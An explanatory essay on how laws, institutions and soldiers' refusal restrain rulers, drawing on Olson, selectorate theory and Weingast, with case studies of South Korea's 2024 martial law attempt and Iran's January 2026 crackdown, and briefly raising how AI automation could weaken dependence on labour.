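# How far laws and institutions restrain the rich and governments, and what AI would change

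## Why powerful people and governments accept limits

Governments, companies and very rich people can harm many people, but in most countries something limits what they do. Courts overturn government orders, voters dismiss presidents, regulators fine companies, and states have signed treaties that forbid conquest. These limits hold unevenly, and it is not obvious why they hold at all, since those who accept them often have the power to ignore them. The powerful accept limits partly because they need other people to work, pay taxes, fight and administer, and those people sometimes refuse. If artificial intelligence (AI) did more of this work, fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

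A *powerful actor* here means a government, ruler, company or very rich person able to harm many others while pursuing its own ends. The harm can come from violence, as when an army fires on a crowd, a state invades its neighbour or a company pays gunmen. It can also come from *destructive competition*, which is rivalry that leaves the rivals or third parties worse off, with or without force. For example, two countries that keep cutting company taxes to attract the same factory can both end up with less revenue, though only one gets the factory. Most competition is not destructive, as when two bakeries on one street make bread cheaper. Violence and destructive competition overlap, since a war is usually both.

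A *formal restraint* is a limit set by a law, court, legislature, election, regulator or treaty. *Compliance* means doing what a court, regulator or treaty requires. *Dependence on labour* is a powerful actor's need for people to produce, pay taxes, fight or administer. It restrains the actor because those people can decide not to carry out an order, which is called *refusal*. When soldiers or police refuse or join the other side, it is called *defection*.

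These definitions often overlap in practice. A court has no troops to enforce its rulings. If judges order a president to release a prisoner and the guard obeys the president instead, the prisoner stays in jail. So a formal restraint often depends on people who could refuse to carry it out. But a strike can stop a government that has broken no law, and a company may pay a fine for something its employees would not have gone on strike over.

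### The ruler who stays

Even a ruler with an army and no court above him can have a reason to protect his subjects. The American economist Mancur Olson found one while reading about 1920s China, where warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that although both lived by theft, Feng had a reason to protect the people he taxed because he stayed in their territory.

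A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps the others out can come back every year, so he gains more by taking only a share and leaving people a reason to plant and save. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because every subject is a source of tax, and to provide roads and public order, because they raise output. Olson called this stake in the whole territory's output an "encompassing interest", and he thought that most governments of any size began this way, without any contract between ruler and ruled.

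How well the ruler behaves depends on his stake in national income. If he takes a third of it in tax, a dollar he spends on roads pays him back only if it adds at least three dollars to national income. He therefore builds far less than would suit his subjects, who gain from any road that adds more than it costs. He also raises the tax rate until the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars, because at that point his third of the loss cancels the gain. His subjects get order and pay the highest tax that still benefits him.

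In Olson's account, an elected majority governs somewhat better than an autocrat, even when its leaders are just as selfish. He supposed a majority that also earns a third of national income in the market. At the autocrat's tax rate, the last dollar it collected would cost it two dollars, one in lost receipts and one in lost earnings, so it prefers a lower rate. But he did not think elections cured the problem. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so by the same rule it has reason to keep demanding favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

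All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, and so becomes a roving bandit again. An autocrat, by definition, faces no judge who could hold him to a promise not to seize assets, and his subjects know this and invest less. This is a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of making a believable promise when one will later have reason to break it.

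A ruler's restraint also depends on where his money comes from. Olson noted that hunting and gathering bands had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to support a guard. Similarly, a ruler cares for his subjects only to the extent that he draws income from them. Two terms help to measure this dependence. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to people for their work, and a *rentier state* is one that lives mainly on income from resources or foreign payments, and little on taxing its people's work.

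Olson relies mostly on historical examples, though he also cites a study by the economists Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer, which found that cities in medieval and early modern Europe grew much faster under less autocratic governments. A more serious problem for his argument is that prosperity can strengthen the people who might remove the ruler. South Korea's dictators built an economy that eventually helped to push them from power, while North Korea stayed poor and its rulers remained in office. A ruler who foresees this may choose less growth than Olson's theory predicts.

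### The supporters he has to keep

Olson wrote of the ruler as a single person with a monopoly of force. The economist Douglass North and his co-authors later objected that rulers always govern through organisations and a coalition of other powerful people, and that a theory has to explain why those people go along. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built a theory on that question in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few dozen generals, police chiefs and businessmen in a dictatorship.

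Suppose a leader has 100 units of revenue to spend on staying in office. He can divide it among his key supporters, or spend it on roads and courts that are worth 1 unit to every person in the country. If he needs 10 supporters, each can get 10 units in cash and would prefer that to the roads and courts. If he needs 1,000, each would get a tenth of a unit, which is too little to keep most of them loyal, and they would prefer the roads and courts. So a leader with a large coalition provides public goods because they are the cheaper way to keep it, and people outside the coalition benefit too.

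In practice the leader need not hand over all 100 units, because a supporter who deserts to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the next coalition. Let R be revenue, W the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A deserter can hope for a share of R/W with probability W/S, which is worth R/S on average. The leader has to pay each of his W supporters slightly more than that, so loyalty costs him a little over R × W/S in total. With a selectorate of 10,000, a coalition of 10 costs about 0.1 of a unit and leaves him 99.9. A coalition of 1,000 costs about 10 and leaves him 90.

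The ratio W/S, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the number of people eligible to be supporters, measures how replaceable supporters are. It helps explain why Stalin's subordinates were very submissive, which the number of supporters alone does not. Under the tsars only aristocrats could hold senior posts in Russia, but the communists opened those posts to everyone, so Stalin could replace any subordinate from an enormous pool. Yet a ruler who can replace any one official may still be unable to do without officials, so refusal restrains a ruler only when many officials refuse together. Olson observed in a footnote that the Stalinist economy came to depend on its managers to an unusual degree, and that this dependence "ultimately proved fatal" to the system.

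Supporters also have a reason to want rules. A follower who suspects that the leader will cheat him once the fighting is over will not risk much for him. A leader can make his promises easier to believe by letting his followers meet in a council, where they can judge together how he treats each of them. He accepts this limit because it helps him recruit followers, which makes him stronger.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks has criticised the theory for assuming that members of a small coalition lose power when their leader does. Many generals and party elders have standing of their own and expect to keep their positions after he goes, so they depend on him less than the theory implies. She also doubts that leaders in different kinds of dictatorship see the same situation in the same way.

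### Why a vote and not a payment

Neither theory explains why people outside the coalition would ever get a share of power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered an explanation based on the commitment problem in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006).

Acemoglu and Robinson begin with a rich minority that holds power and a poorer majority that has no vote. Olson had explained why such a majority can seldom use its numbers. In a country of a million people, each person who joins a revolt bears all of his own risk but receives about a millionth of the gain, so a shared interest in revolt is not enough to make people rise up. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that organising is hard but add that it is sometimes possible, for instance after a lost war or in an economic crisis, and that the threat of revolt is then real for a few weeks or months.

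In those weeks the elite can use force, or it can offer money, land or lower taxes. Money is the cheaper offer, but the protesters know that once they go home and the crisis passes, the elite will have every reason to take the concession back. Unless they expect another good chance to revolt soon, they have no reason to accept. The vote is a more believable offer because it gives the majority a say over future taxes, and people keep it after the protests end. The British Reform Act of 1832, which Parliament passed after riots in several cities, is one of the paper's cases.

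Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to emerge most readily where inequality is moderate. In a fairly equal society, few people want a revolution, so the threat is too weak to make the elite give way. In a very unequal one, the elite would lose so much under majority rule that it prefers to use force.

Olson explained the earlier English settlement of 1688–89 differently, as the result of a stalemate within the elite. The civil wars earlier in the century had been costly and had produced no lasting winner, and after the defeat of the Stuart kings no faction was strong enough to impose its will on the others. None had any reason to give the new monarchs, William and Mary, the power to set up another autocracy, so the factions settled on a parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. Olson allowed, though only in a parenthesis, that later groups won the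 vote partly because those who already had it would have suffered from suppressing them, which is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's view. The two accounts can both be right about different dates, but Olson's focuses on rivals within the elite, while Acemoglu and Robinson's focuses on crowds, workers and soldiers.

### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

A vote matters only if a government that loses the election leaves office. To explain why a government would leave, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials must find it in their own interest to respect limits on their power, and that they will only if citizens can act together when an official oversteps.

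His later article, *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005), starts from a society of three people: a sovereign, who controls the government, and two citizens who have to police him. The sovereign needs the support of at least one citizen to stay in power. If both resist, he must back down, but a citizen who resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. The sovereign takes the first citizen's land. She would resist if she expected her neighbour to join her. But the neighbour has lost nothing, and the sovereign may have given him part of the land to keep him quiet, so he does not resist. She foresees this and does not resist either, so the sovereign keeps the land. The next year he can change partners and take the neighbour's land instead.

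The two citizens can restrain the sovereign by agreeing beforehand on a limit and treating a violation against either of them as a violation against both. If he expects this response, the limit is *self-enforcing*, meaning that he keeps to it because breaking it would leave him worse off. To act together, the citizens need a common signal more than a common idea of justice, and the signal must be public enough for each to know that the other has seen it.

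England after 1688 is an example of such a signal. The Bill of Rights forbade the king to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The ban could not physically stop a king who already had the army, but it meant that a king who planned to crush Parliament by force would have to do something plainly illegal early on, while his opponents still had time to organise. North and Weingast argued more broadly in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the settlement let the English government make believable promises about property. Historians have disputed how much of this was new. Steven Pincus and James Robinson pointed out in 2011 that none of the reforms North and Weingast highlighted broke sharply with earlier practice. That weakens the claim about 1688 more than it weakens the theory, which requires people to recognise a limit, whether or not it is new.

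Written limits often fail. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimated the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years. People who uphold the law together because they need one another may also keep upholding a law that badly harms some of them, as long as the legal system serves the rest well enough.

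### A ruler's choice in numbers

This example and its figures are invented. A ruler values his position at 100. Crowds are demanding an elected parliament with control over taxes, and he will fall if he does nothing. He can concede and lose 30 in power and income, or he can turn to *repression*, the use of force, arrest or surveillance to stop people from opposing those in power. If he chooses repression, he must pay the soldiers and police, output falls as people strike or stay at home, and there is a 20% risk that the troops defect and he loses everything.

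| | Concede | Repress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and income given up | 30 | 0 |
| Extra pay for soldiers and police | 0 | 5 |
| Lost output | 0 | 15 |
| Risk of defection (20% of 100) | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 40 |

He concedes, because 30 is less than 40. Nothing in the table requires him to be kind or to respect any law.

Only 5 of the 40 is money he pays out. The other 35 comes from the possibility that people might stop working or soldiers might refuse to shoot. His decision also depends on the risk of defection, which nobody can observe. With pay and lost output fixed at 20, repression and concession cost the same when that risk is 10%, and below that he sends in the troops. He has to rely on his own estimate, which may be wrong, and a ruler surrounded by frightened subordinates has good reason to distrust what they tell him about the army's loyalty. Both the lost output and the risk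 of defection could shrink if machines did the work, which is the subject of a 2026 model of automation and repression.

The table includes no court or constitution, but formal law can still affect the figures in it. Suppose the constitution plainly forbids troops to fire on civilians. A soldier ordered to fire then has some reason to expect the soldier next to him to refuse too, as in Weingast's account, and the risk of defection may be 20% instead of 8%. The law would have changed the outcome without a court ruling. In a country where no soldier would refuse, the same clause would not change the calculation.

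### Norms and beliefs

Conscience, religion and habit also seem to lead people to accept limits. Rulers are sometimes ashamed or devout, soldiers refuse to kill unarmed people because they think it wrong, and most citizens obey most laws without calculating whether it benefits them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, review experiments in which people in many cultures choose fair divisions of money and punish those who behave badly, even at their own expense. They also cite work by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more likely to comply with rules they believe treat them fairly. Religion has limited rulers too. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2023), in *Missing Discussions*, study Islamic political thought, in which divine law bound the ruler. They argue that the idea of binding him through institutions was probably absent. Their model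 separates policies that divine law covers from those it does not. For example, the law might fix a tax of 10% on certain goods but let the ruler decide much of how to use the revenue.

Olson called appeals to democratic cultures and selfless leaders an "ad hoc evasion". Saying that a country is free because its people love freedom does not help predict which country will be free next. He admitted that pure self-interest is a caricature of human motives. He kept the assumption because it made him attribute the same motives to dictators and democrats, and so explain any difference in their conduct by their situations. Hadfield and Weingast similarly object that theories based on a taste for obeying the law do not explain where that taste comes from. They argue that ordinary people enforce rules by refusing to cooperate with rule-breakers or by damaging their reputations. This works only if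 people share a standard for what deserves punishment, and some institution has to state that standard in a way that is stable, open, general and clear. They concede that they do not know how to build such an order where none exists.

The reply is fair as a point about explanation, but it does not show that norms fail to restrain anyone. The hypothetical ruler's calculation already includes some of their effects, since the 20% reflects a conscript's conscience and his fear of what his family would say. It leaves out rulers who would not give the order whatever they stood to gain, and such people have existed. The calculation also shows something that discussions of norms often miss, which is that the effect of a person's conscience depends on whether the ruler needs that person. A soldier who refuses can stop a massacre, but a bystander who objects may only be able to witness it.

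The numbers in this sum aren't known for real events, so an observer has to ask questions that can be answered from the record instead. Who wanted what? Was the restraint a formal one, people's refusal, or a mixture? Who had to cooperate for the order or ruling to take effect, and could they have refused? What harm still happened? The last question matters because a limit may hold only after people have died or lost their property.

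## Soldiers ordered against civilians: South Korea in 2024 and Iran in 2026

The ruler in the invented example has to guess how many of his soldiers would refuse. In September 2024, opposition lawmakers in South Korea asked Kim Yong-hyun, the nominee for defence minister, whether he would recommend martial law, under which the army takes charge of public order and some civil rights are suspended. Kim called the talk out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" Three months later he and President Yoon Suk Yeol gave the order. Some of the military followed it, some stalled, and it failed within about six hours without a death. In January 2026, Iran's leaders sent their forces against much larger crowds, killing thousands of people.

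### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon, a conservative and former chief prosecutor, had faced a hostile National Assembly since he took office in 2022. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachment motions against his officials, and in late 2024 the opposition was cutting his budget. According to Kim's later indictment, Yoon met Kim and other loyal officers about ten times from March 2024 to discuss martial law. The defence minister at the time objected, and Yoon replaced him with Kim. Yoon also gave several senior posts to men from his old high school, including command of military counterintelligence.

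The South Korean constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must notify the Assembly at once, and a majority of its 300 members can vote to end martial law. He cannot suspend the Assembly, and members may be arrested during martial law only if caught committing a crime. To keep martial law in force against the opposition, Yoon therefore had to prevent the Assembly from gathering 151 votes to end it. In 2017, military officers had drafted a secret plan to detain lawmakers so that too few would be left to end martial law.

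On 3 December 2024, at about seven in the evening, Yoon and Kim met the heads of the national and Seoul police and, according to investigators, gave them a list of about ten people to arrest. Shortly after ten, Yoon told a group of ministers what he was about to do in a five-minute meeting. He went on television at 10.23 p.m. and declared martial law at 10.27, accusing the opposition of working against the state. The decree that followed banned all activity by the Assembly and the political parties. At 10.30 Kim told the country's senior commanders by video link that he would punish anyone who disobeyed.

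According to a later defence ministry report, the force had about 1,580 troops, 12 helicopters and more than 9,000 rounds of live ammunition. Police closed off the Assembly, and some lawmakers climbed the wall to get in. Soldiers tried a back door at 12.12 a.m. and broke in through windows at 12.36. The lawmakers opened their session at 12.48. Two minutes later Yoon and Kim ordered two generals, Kwak Jong-geun of the Special Warfare Command and Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command, to force the doors of the chamber. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told Kwak and others to "drag out all the people in there". *SPECIAL NOTE* gives the verdict in English.

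No soldier entered the chamber. At 1.02 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present, some of them from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The troops began to withdraw nine minutes later. Yoon did not accept the result until 4.26, and his cabinet formally ended martial law at 4.30.

The lawmakers had 39 votes more than they needed, so soldiers who removed 40 of them before one o'clock would have stopped the vote.

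### Officers who stalled

Much of what is known about the soldiers' conduct comes from officers' testimony, first to the Assembly and later to the Constitutional Court and the criminal courts. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a unit of the Capital Defense Command, told the Constitutional Court that Lee had ordered him to go in and bring the lawmakers out. He did not think his men could carry out the order, and he told the troops following him to wait on the far side of a bridge over the Han River. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, told the criminal court that he too had received the order and had not passed it on to his men.

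Yoon also called Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, at 10.53 p.m. and told him to help military counterintelligence make arrests. Hong testified that the arrest list included the opposition leader Lee Jae Myung, the speaker of the Assembly and the leader of Yoon's own party. Hong thought the president had lost his mind. He refused to help, and Yoon dismissed him.

Others obeyed as slowly as they could. Yoon had sent troops to the National Election Commission because he suspected fraud in that year's parliamentary election. Some of the counterintelligence troops on their way to a commission building in Suwon drove slowly and pulled in at rest stops. A lawmaker later reported that some had stopped to eat noodles at a convenience store, and that when a major questioned the order, a brigadier general assaulted him and forced him onto the bus.

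But many people obeyed. At the commission's headquarters, troops took the phones of the staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. The national police chief blockaded the Assembly after Yoon called him six times. Park Sung-jae, the justice minister, told the head of the prison service to check how much room the prisons had. An appeals court convicted him for this and other acts, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court slashes ex-justice minister's sentence to 9 years* (2026). Far more people probably cooperated that night than refused. The refusals had such a large effect because they came from the few officers whose troops could have stopped the lawmakers from voting.

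The testimony should be treated with some caution, because an officer who expects prosecutors to question him has good reason to say he delayed out of conscience, when he may have been confused, badly briefed or waiting to see who would win. Some units had heard only that there was a serious situation involving North Korea. But the officers' accounts have some support, because armed soldiers were inside the building for 26 minutes before the vote and did not force their way into the chamber, though only lawmakers, their staff and some furniture stood in their way.

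### Removal and punishment

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away from the vote. On 14 December, 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the required two-thirds. The opposition had only 192 seats, so at least 12 members of his party voted against him. In the terms of *The Logic of Political Survival*, he had lost part of his winning coalition.

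Yoon's arrest showed again how much a legal order depends on the people who carry it out. When investigators came to his residence with an arrest warrant on 3 January 2025, about 200 of his guards and soldiers blocked them, and they left without him. Police came back in much larger numbers on 15 January. Most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators arrested him.

On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none. The judges accepted that the opposition had used impeachment to an unusual degree and should have been readier to compromise, but they held that this was a political dispute for which the constitution provided other remedies. They rejected Yoon's claim that he had meant only to warn the public, since he had also sent troops to stop the Assembly from voting. They credited the Assembly's quick response to citizens who resisted and to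 the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". The presidential office lowered its flag within 20 minutes of the ruling, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. In June voters elected Lee Jae Myung, who had been on the arrest list, as president.

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The judges treated sending soldiers to the Assembly as the core of the crime, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). They called his complaints about the opposition a motive, not a defence: "One cannot steal a candle simply because one intends to read the Bible." They delivered the verdict in the same courtroom where the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan received a death sentence for insurrection in 1996, later reduced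 to life in prison.

Most of these cases are still moving through the courts. The main ones stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Defendant | Charge | First sentence | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yoon | Leading an insurrection | Life | Appeal ruling due on 26 January 2027 |
| Yoon | Resisting arrest, falsifying documents | 5 years | 7 years, final since July 2026 |
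| Yoon | Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 30 years | 23 years on appeal |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Part in the insurrection | 30 years | On appeal |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | Part in the insurrection | 23 years | 15 years on appeal, then partly reversed and sent back |
| Park Sung-jae, justice minister | Part in the insurrection | 25 years | 9 years on appeal |

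The special counsel, who leads the prosecution, has asked the appeals court to sentence Yoon to death. South Korea has not executed anyone since 1997, but by law the only other penalties for leading an insurrection are two forms of life imprisonment (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). Yoon told the same court in November that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

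The drone case concerns an earlier stage of the plan. On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea hoping that Pyongyang would retaliate and give him grounds for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court still cut his sentence because it read the offence of benefiting the enemy more narrowly than the lower court had. Only his seven-year sentence for resisting arrest and falsifying documents has become final. The Supreme Court upheld it in July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

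Han's case has been the hardest for the courts. He had called ministers to the meeting that Yoon held before going on television, and the lower courts saw this as helping to make the decree look lawful. On 19 November the Supreme Court disagreed. The majority reasoned that the meeting could not have constrained Yoon and did not prove that Han meant to help him, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The three dissenting justices replied that Han had known the decree was illegal and had done nothing except gather the ministers. Leaders of the governing party accused the chief justice of a "judicial insurrection", and some threatened to impeach him, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Yoon had tried to shut this party's lawmakers out of the Assembly, and if it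 punishes judges for an acquittal, it will weaken the courts that helped to protect it.

### What the law added to refusal

The outcome depended on both the constitution and the soldiers. Without the officers who stalled, the Assembly would probably not have voted. The courts might have acted later, but Yoon's men had also tried to locate a former chief justice and other retired judges for possible arrest, so the courts might not have stayed free to act.

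Without the constitutional rule, though, the officers would probably have had nothing to wait for. The rule gave lawmakers a definite target, 151 votes, which they could reach in one night. It also gave soldiers a public sign that their orders had become illegal, which is close to the common signal that Weingast thought citizens need to act together. A sergeant could recognize that sign from the Assembly's vote, which was on live television, without having to judge whether the opposition had abused its powers.

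So officers only had to delay by perhaps an hour, and after that the law did much to coordinate them. Their refusal did not have to be heroic or even widespread. Few had to refuse a superior in person, which is far more dangerous than driving slowly.

Luck and bad planning also helped. Yoon sent a small force, at short notice, against a parliament in the middle of a capital city. The secrecy behind this may have resulted from his dependence on other people, because briefing the army thoroughly would have given it more time to object.

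### Iran in January 2026

The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops after the currency fell to a record low. They spread across the country within days, and many protesters called for the end of the Islamic Republic. The largest crowds came out on 8 and 9 January 2026, after Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, urged people to gather. The government cut off the internet on the evening of 8 January. Over the next two nights security forces fired live ammunition into crowds in Tehran and many other cities.

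Nobody has established how many people they killed. The published figures differ by a factor of almost twelve.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian government, January 2026 | 3,117 | An official count that includes members of the security forces |
| HRANA, a human rights news agency based in the United States, February 2026 | About 7,000 | Cases it had verified one by one, with more than 11,000 still under review |
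| Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, January 2026 | At least 5,000, possibly 20,000 | Reports reaching her, including from doctors |
| Two health ministry officials quoted by *Time*, January 2026 | Up to 30,000 | Their own estimate for 8 and 9 January alone |
| Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, January 2026 | More than 36,500 | Documents it said it had obtained, which others have not confirmed |

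The government had a reason to keep its number low, and it blamed many of the deaths on armed "terrorists". Iran International is hostile to the government and had a reason to report a high number. HRANA's figure is the most useful of the five because it is based on individual cases. It is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate, since families under pressure from the police do not always report a death and the internet shutdown made names harder to collect. Even the official figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest anywhere in recent decades.

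There is little evidence of defection. Before the protests, Pahlavi claimed that tens of thousands of soldiers and officials had registered with him as willing to change sides, but nobody outside his circle has verified this. Opposition media and human rights groups reported that the authorities had arrested some individuals who had refused to shoot. No sizeable unit is known to have joined the protesters or protected them from another unit. The protests subsided in the second half of January, and the government was still in power when the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February.

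This comparison probably understates quiet refusal in Iran. The Korean officers' rest stops and convenience-store noodles became public because Yoon lost, and courts and parliament then called witnesses. An Iranian policeman who fired over people's heads has good reason to keep it secret. Still, so many people died in two nights that it is hard to believe large numbers refused.

Iran also had written limits. Article 27 of its constitution permits unarmed public gatherings that do not violate the principles of Islam. But the supreme leader commanded the armed forces and appointed the head of the judiciary, and no assembly could have ended the crackdown by a vote. An Iranian officer who stalled for an hour could not have expected another institution to cancel his orders.

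### What keeps soldiers obedient

In the winter of 1978–79 conscripts deserted from the Iranian shah's army in growing numbers, and on 11 February 1979 its commanders declared themselves neutral, which ended the monarchy. The revolutionaries who took over did not trust the army, so they left it to guard the borders and created a second force, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, to defend the new system against its opponents at home.

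Rulers elsewhere have done the same. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the political scientist James Quinlivan described how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria each kept a parallel military that could fight the regular one. These forces are meant partly to prevent coups, but because they have a separate chain of command, the ruler can also call on them if regular soldiers refuse to fire. A regular officer who wants to protect a crowd has to consider that the other force may fire on him. In South Korea, the special forces, the capital's garrison and counterintelligence all answered to the same ministry, and none of them existed to fight the others.

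Recruitment matters as much, because the Guards draw on the Basij, a volunteer militia with branches in neighbourhoods, universities and workplaces, whose members tend to come from families that already support the system. Members receive political and religious instruction, and some get easier access to university places, loans and jobs. The Guards also control large businesses, so senior officers stand to lose much more than a salary if the government falls. The state can pay for some of this with oil revenue. The system selects people for their beliefs and then rewards them, so ideology and material interest are difficult to separate.

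Some rulers recruit from one religious or ethnic group. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy had recruited its security forces mainly from Sunnis, many of them foreigners, and in 2011 those forces faced a mostly Shia crowd demanding reform. Theodore McLauchlin argued in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) that such recruitment makes the favoured group very loyal, because its members expect to suffer together if the ruler falls, but gives everyone else in the army a stronger reason to leave. In Syria after 2011, many Sunni soldiers deserted while units under officers from President Bashar al-Assad's Alawite minority mostly held together, and he stayed in power for another 13 years.

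Fear of punishment can keep even an unwilling soldier in line, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose he thinks there is a probability q that the government will fall. If he refuses and it survives, he suffers a punishment R. If he obeys and it falls, he suffers a punishment F for what he did. Leaving conscience aside, he refuses when

q × F > (1 − q) × R, which is the same as q > R / (R + F).

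The following numbers are invented. In a country where a soldier who refuses loses his job and spends a short time in prison, R might be 30. If he would face something similar for obeying an illegal order, F is also 30, and he refuses once he thinks the government is more likely than not to fall. Where refusal can mean execution and nobody has ever gone to prison for shooting protesters, R might be 90 and F only 10. He then refuses only once he is 90% sure the government will fall, and by that time his refusal makes little difference to whether it does.

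The trials in Seoul raise F, the punishment a future officer expects for obeying if the attempt fails. If he now puts F at 70, and R, the punishment for refusing if the attempt succeeds, stays at 30, he will refuse when he thinks the chance of failure is more than 30%. The courts have mostly convicted commanders and ministers, so the trials should have the strongest effect on people who pass orders down.

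Once soldiers have killed, the same threat can give them a reason to keep obeying. A soldier who has already fired into a crowd faces F whatever he does next, unless the opposition can promise him an amnesty that he believes, so his safest course may be to help keep the government in power. This is another commitment problem, this time on the protesters' side. It suggests that soldiers are most likely to refuse before the first large killing, and that if they obey on the first night, they are less likely to refuse on the second.

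Soldiers face the same coordination problem as Weingast's citizens. The soldiers in a unit may shoot even when all of them would prefer not to, if each thinks the others will.

### The record of mass protest

Two cases are too few to show how often soldiers refuse orders or how much difference it makes. The best-known attempt to answer these questions statistically is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent and counted it as a success if it achieved its stated goal, normally within a year of its peak, and had clearly contributed to the result.

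By Chenoweth and Stephan's count, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Their explanation depends heavily on people refusing to obey. More people, including the old, the cautious and the relatives of policemen, can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. A large and varied crowd disrupts more of the economy and is harder to shoot at, because a soldier may know someone in it. Chenoweth and Stephan also found that campaigns were more likely to succeed where members of the security forces defected.

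That last result is easy to read too much into, because soldiers are more willing to desert a government that they think is about to fall. In a dataset that records whether defection occurred at some point in a campaign, it is hard to distinguish defections that caused a government's collapse from those that happened because soldiers already expected it.

Other scholars have questioned the coding. In *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2016), Fabrice Lehoucq disputed how the dataset described several Central American cases. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that many supposedly nonviolent movements included riots, arson and fights with the police, and that this unarmed violence often accompanied political opening. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin added campaigns he thought the dataset had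 wrongly left out and separated unarmed violence from strict nonviolence. The advantage of nonviolence then largely disappeared.

The data also exclude any protest that the police break up before it reaches 1,000 people. If well-organised governments stop most protests that early, the success rate among the rest makes protest look more effective than it is. The violent campaigns may have faced harsher governments from the start, in which case the choice of method does not explain the whole gap between 53% and 26%.

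The criticisms weaken the comparison between violent and nonviolent methods more than the claim about refusal. People who throw stones at the police are not guerrillas, and movements that include them still depend on strikes, large numbers of people and soldiers' reluctance to kill. It is an open question whether stone-throwing helps or hurts these movements, but that matters less here.

Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019 and to more than 600 campaigns in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), and found a worrying decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns. They had succeeded in more than 40% of cases in every decade from the 1960s, and in about 65% during the 1990s, but after 2010 they succeeded in less than 34%. Violent campaigns did worse still, at about 8%.

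She attributes the fall partly to changes in the protests themselves. The average nonviolent campaign drew about 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only about 1.3% since 2010. Recent movements have also relied more on marches, which are easy to call on social media, and less on strikes, which take longer to organise but put more pressure on the government. Governments, meanwhile, have learned from one another how to watch organisers, split movements and keep their own forces loyal. Some campaigns of the 2010s had not finished when she counted, so part of the fall could be temporary, but timing alone can hardly explain such a large drop during the period with the most protest on record.

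Chenoweth also proposed the often-repeated rule that no government has survived a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and describes the rule as a pattern in past cases, not a law. In Iran, 3.5% would be about three million people. There is no reliable count of how many people protested in January, so the crackdown is not evidence for or against the rule. Bahrain is more instructive, because the monarchy had recruited its forces from people who had little in common with the protesters.

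### How strong a restraint

Refusal can stop a government within hours, which no court can do on its own, but it is unreliable. Even on the figures most favourable to protest, nearly half of the large nonviolent campaigns of the twentieth century failed, and about two in three have failed since 2010. A citizen deciding whether to join a march cannot know beforehand whether her campaign will succeed.

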